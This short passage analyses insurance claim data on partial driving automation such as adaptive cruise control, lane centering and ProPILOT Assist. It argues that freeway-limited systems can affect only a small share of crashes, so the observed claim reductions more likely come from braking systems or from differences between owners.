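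The effect of partial automation is therefore hard to measure from insurance claims. The BMWs with adaptive cruise control had property damage liability claims 25% below those of unequipped cars, and adding lane centering did not change that figure. HLDI likewise found no further reduction for Rogues with ProPILOT Assist. Claims also include parking damage, so the relevant share is even smaller than 6%, and a system that worked well on freeways would hardly have changed either result.

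BMWs with adaptive cruise control and AEB had 14% fewer property damage liability claims than those with AEB alone (0.753 ÷ 0.872 = 0.86). If drivers used cruise control mainly on interstates, the same limit applies, and it could not have prevented that many crashes. The more capable AEB that came with it is a better explanation. So are differences between owners, since cars with that package accounted for less than 1% of the insured time.

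The 6% limit applies to systems that drivers use only on interstates. Including other freeways would raise it somewhat. A system that people also used on ordinary streets could affect many more crashes, but to prevent most of them it would have to handle junctions, pedestrians and oncoming traffic.
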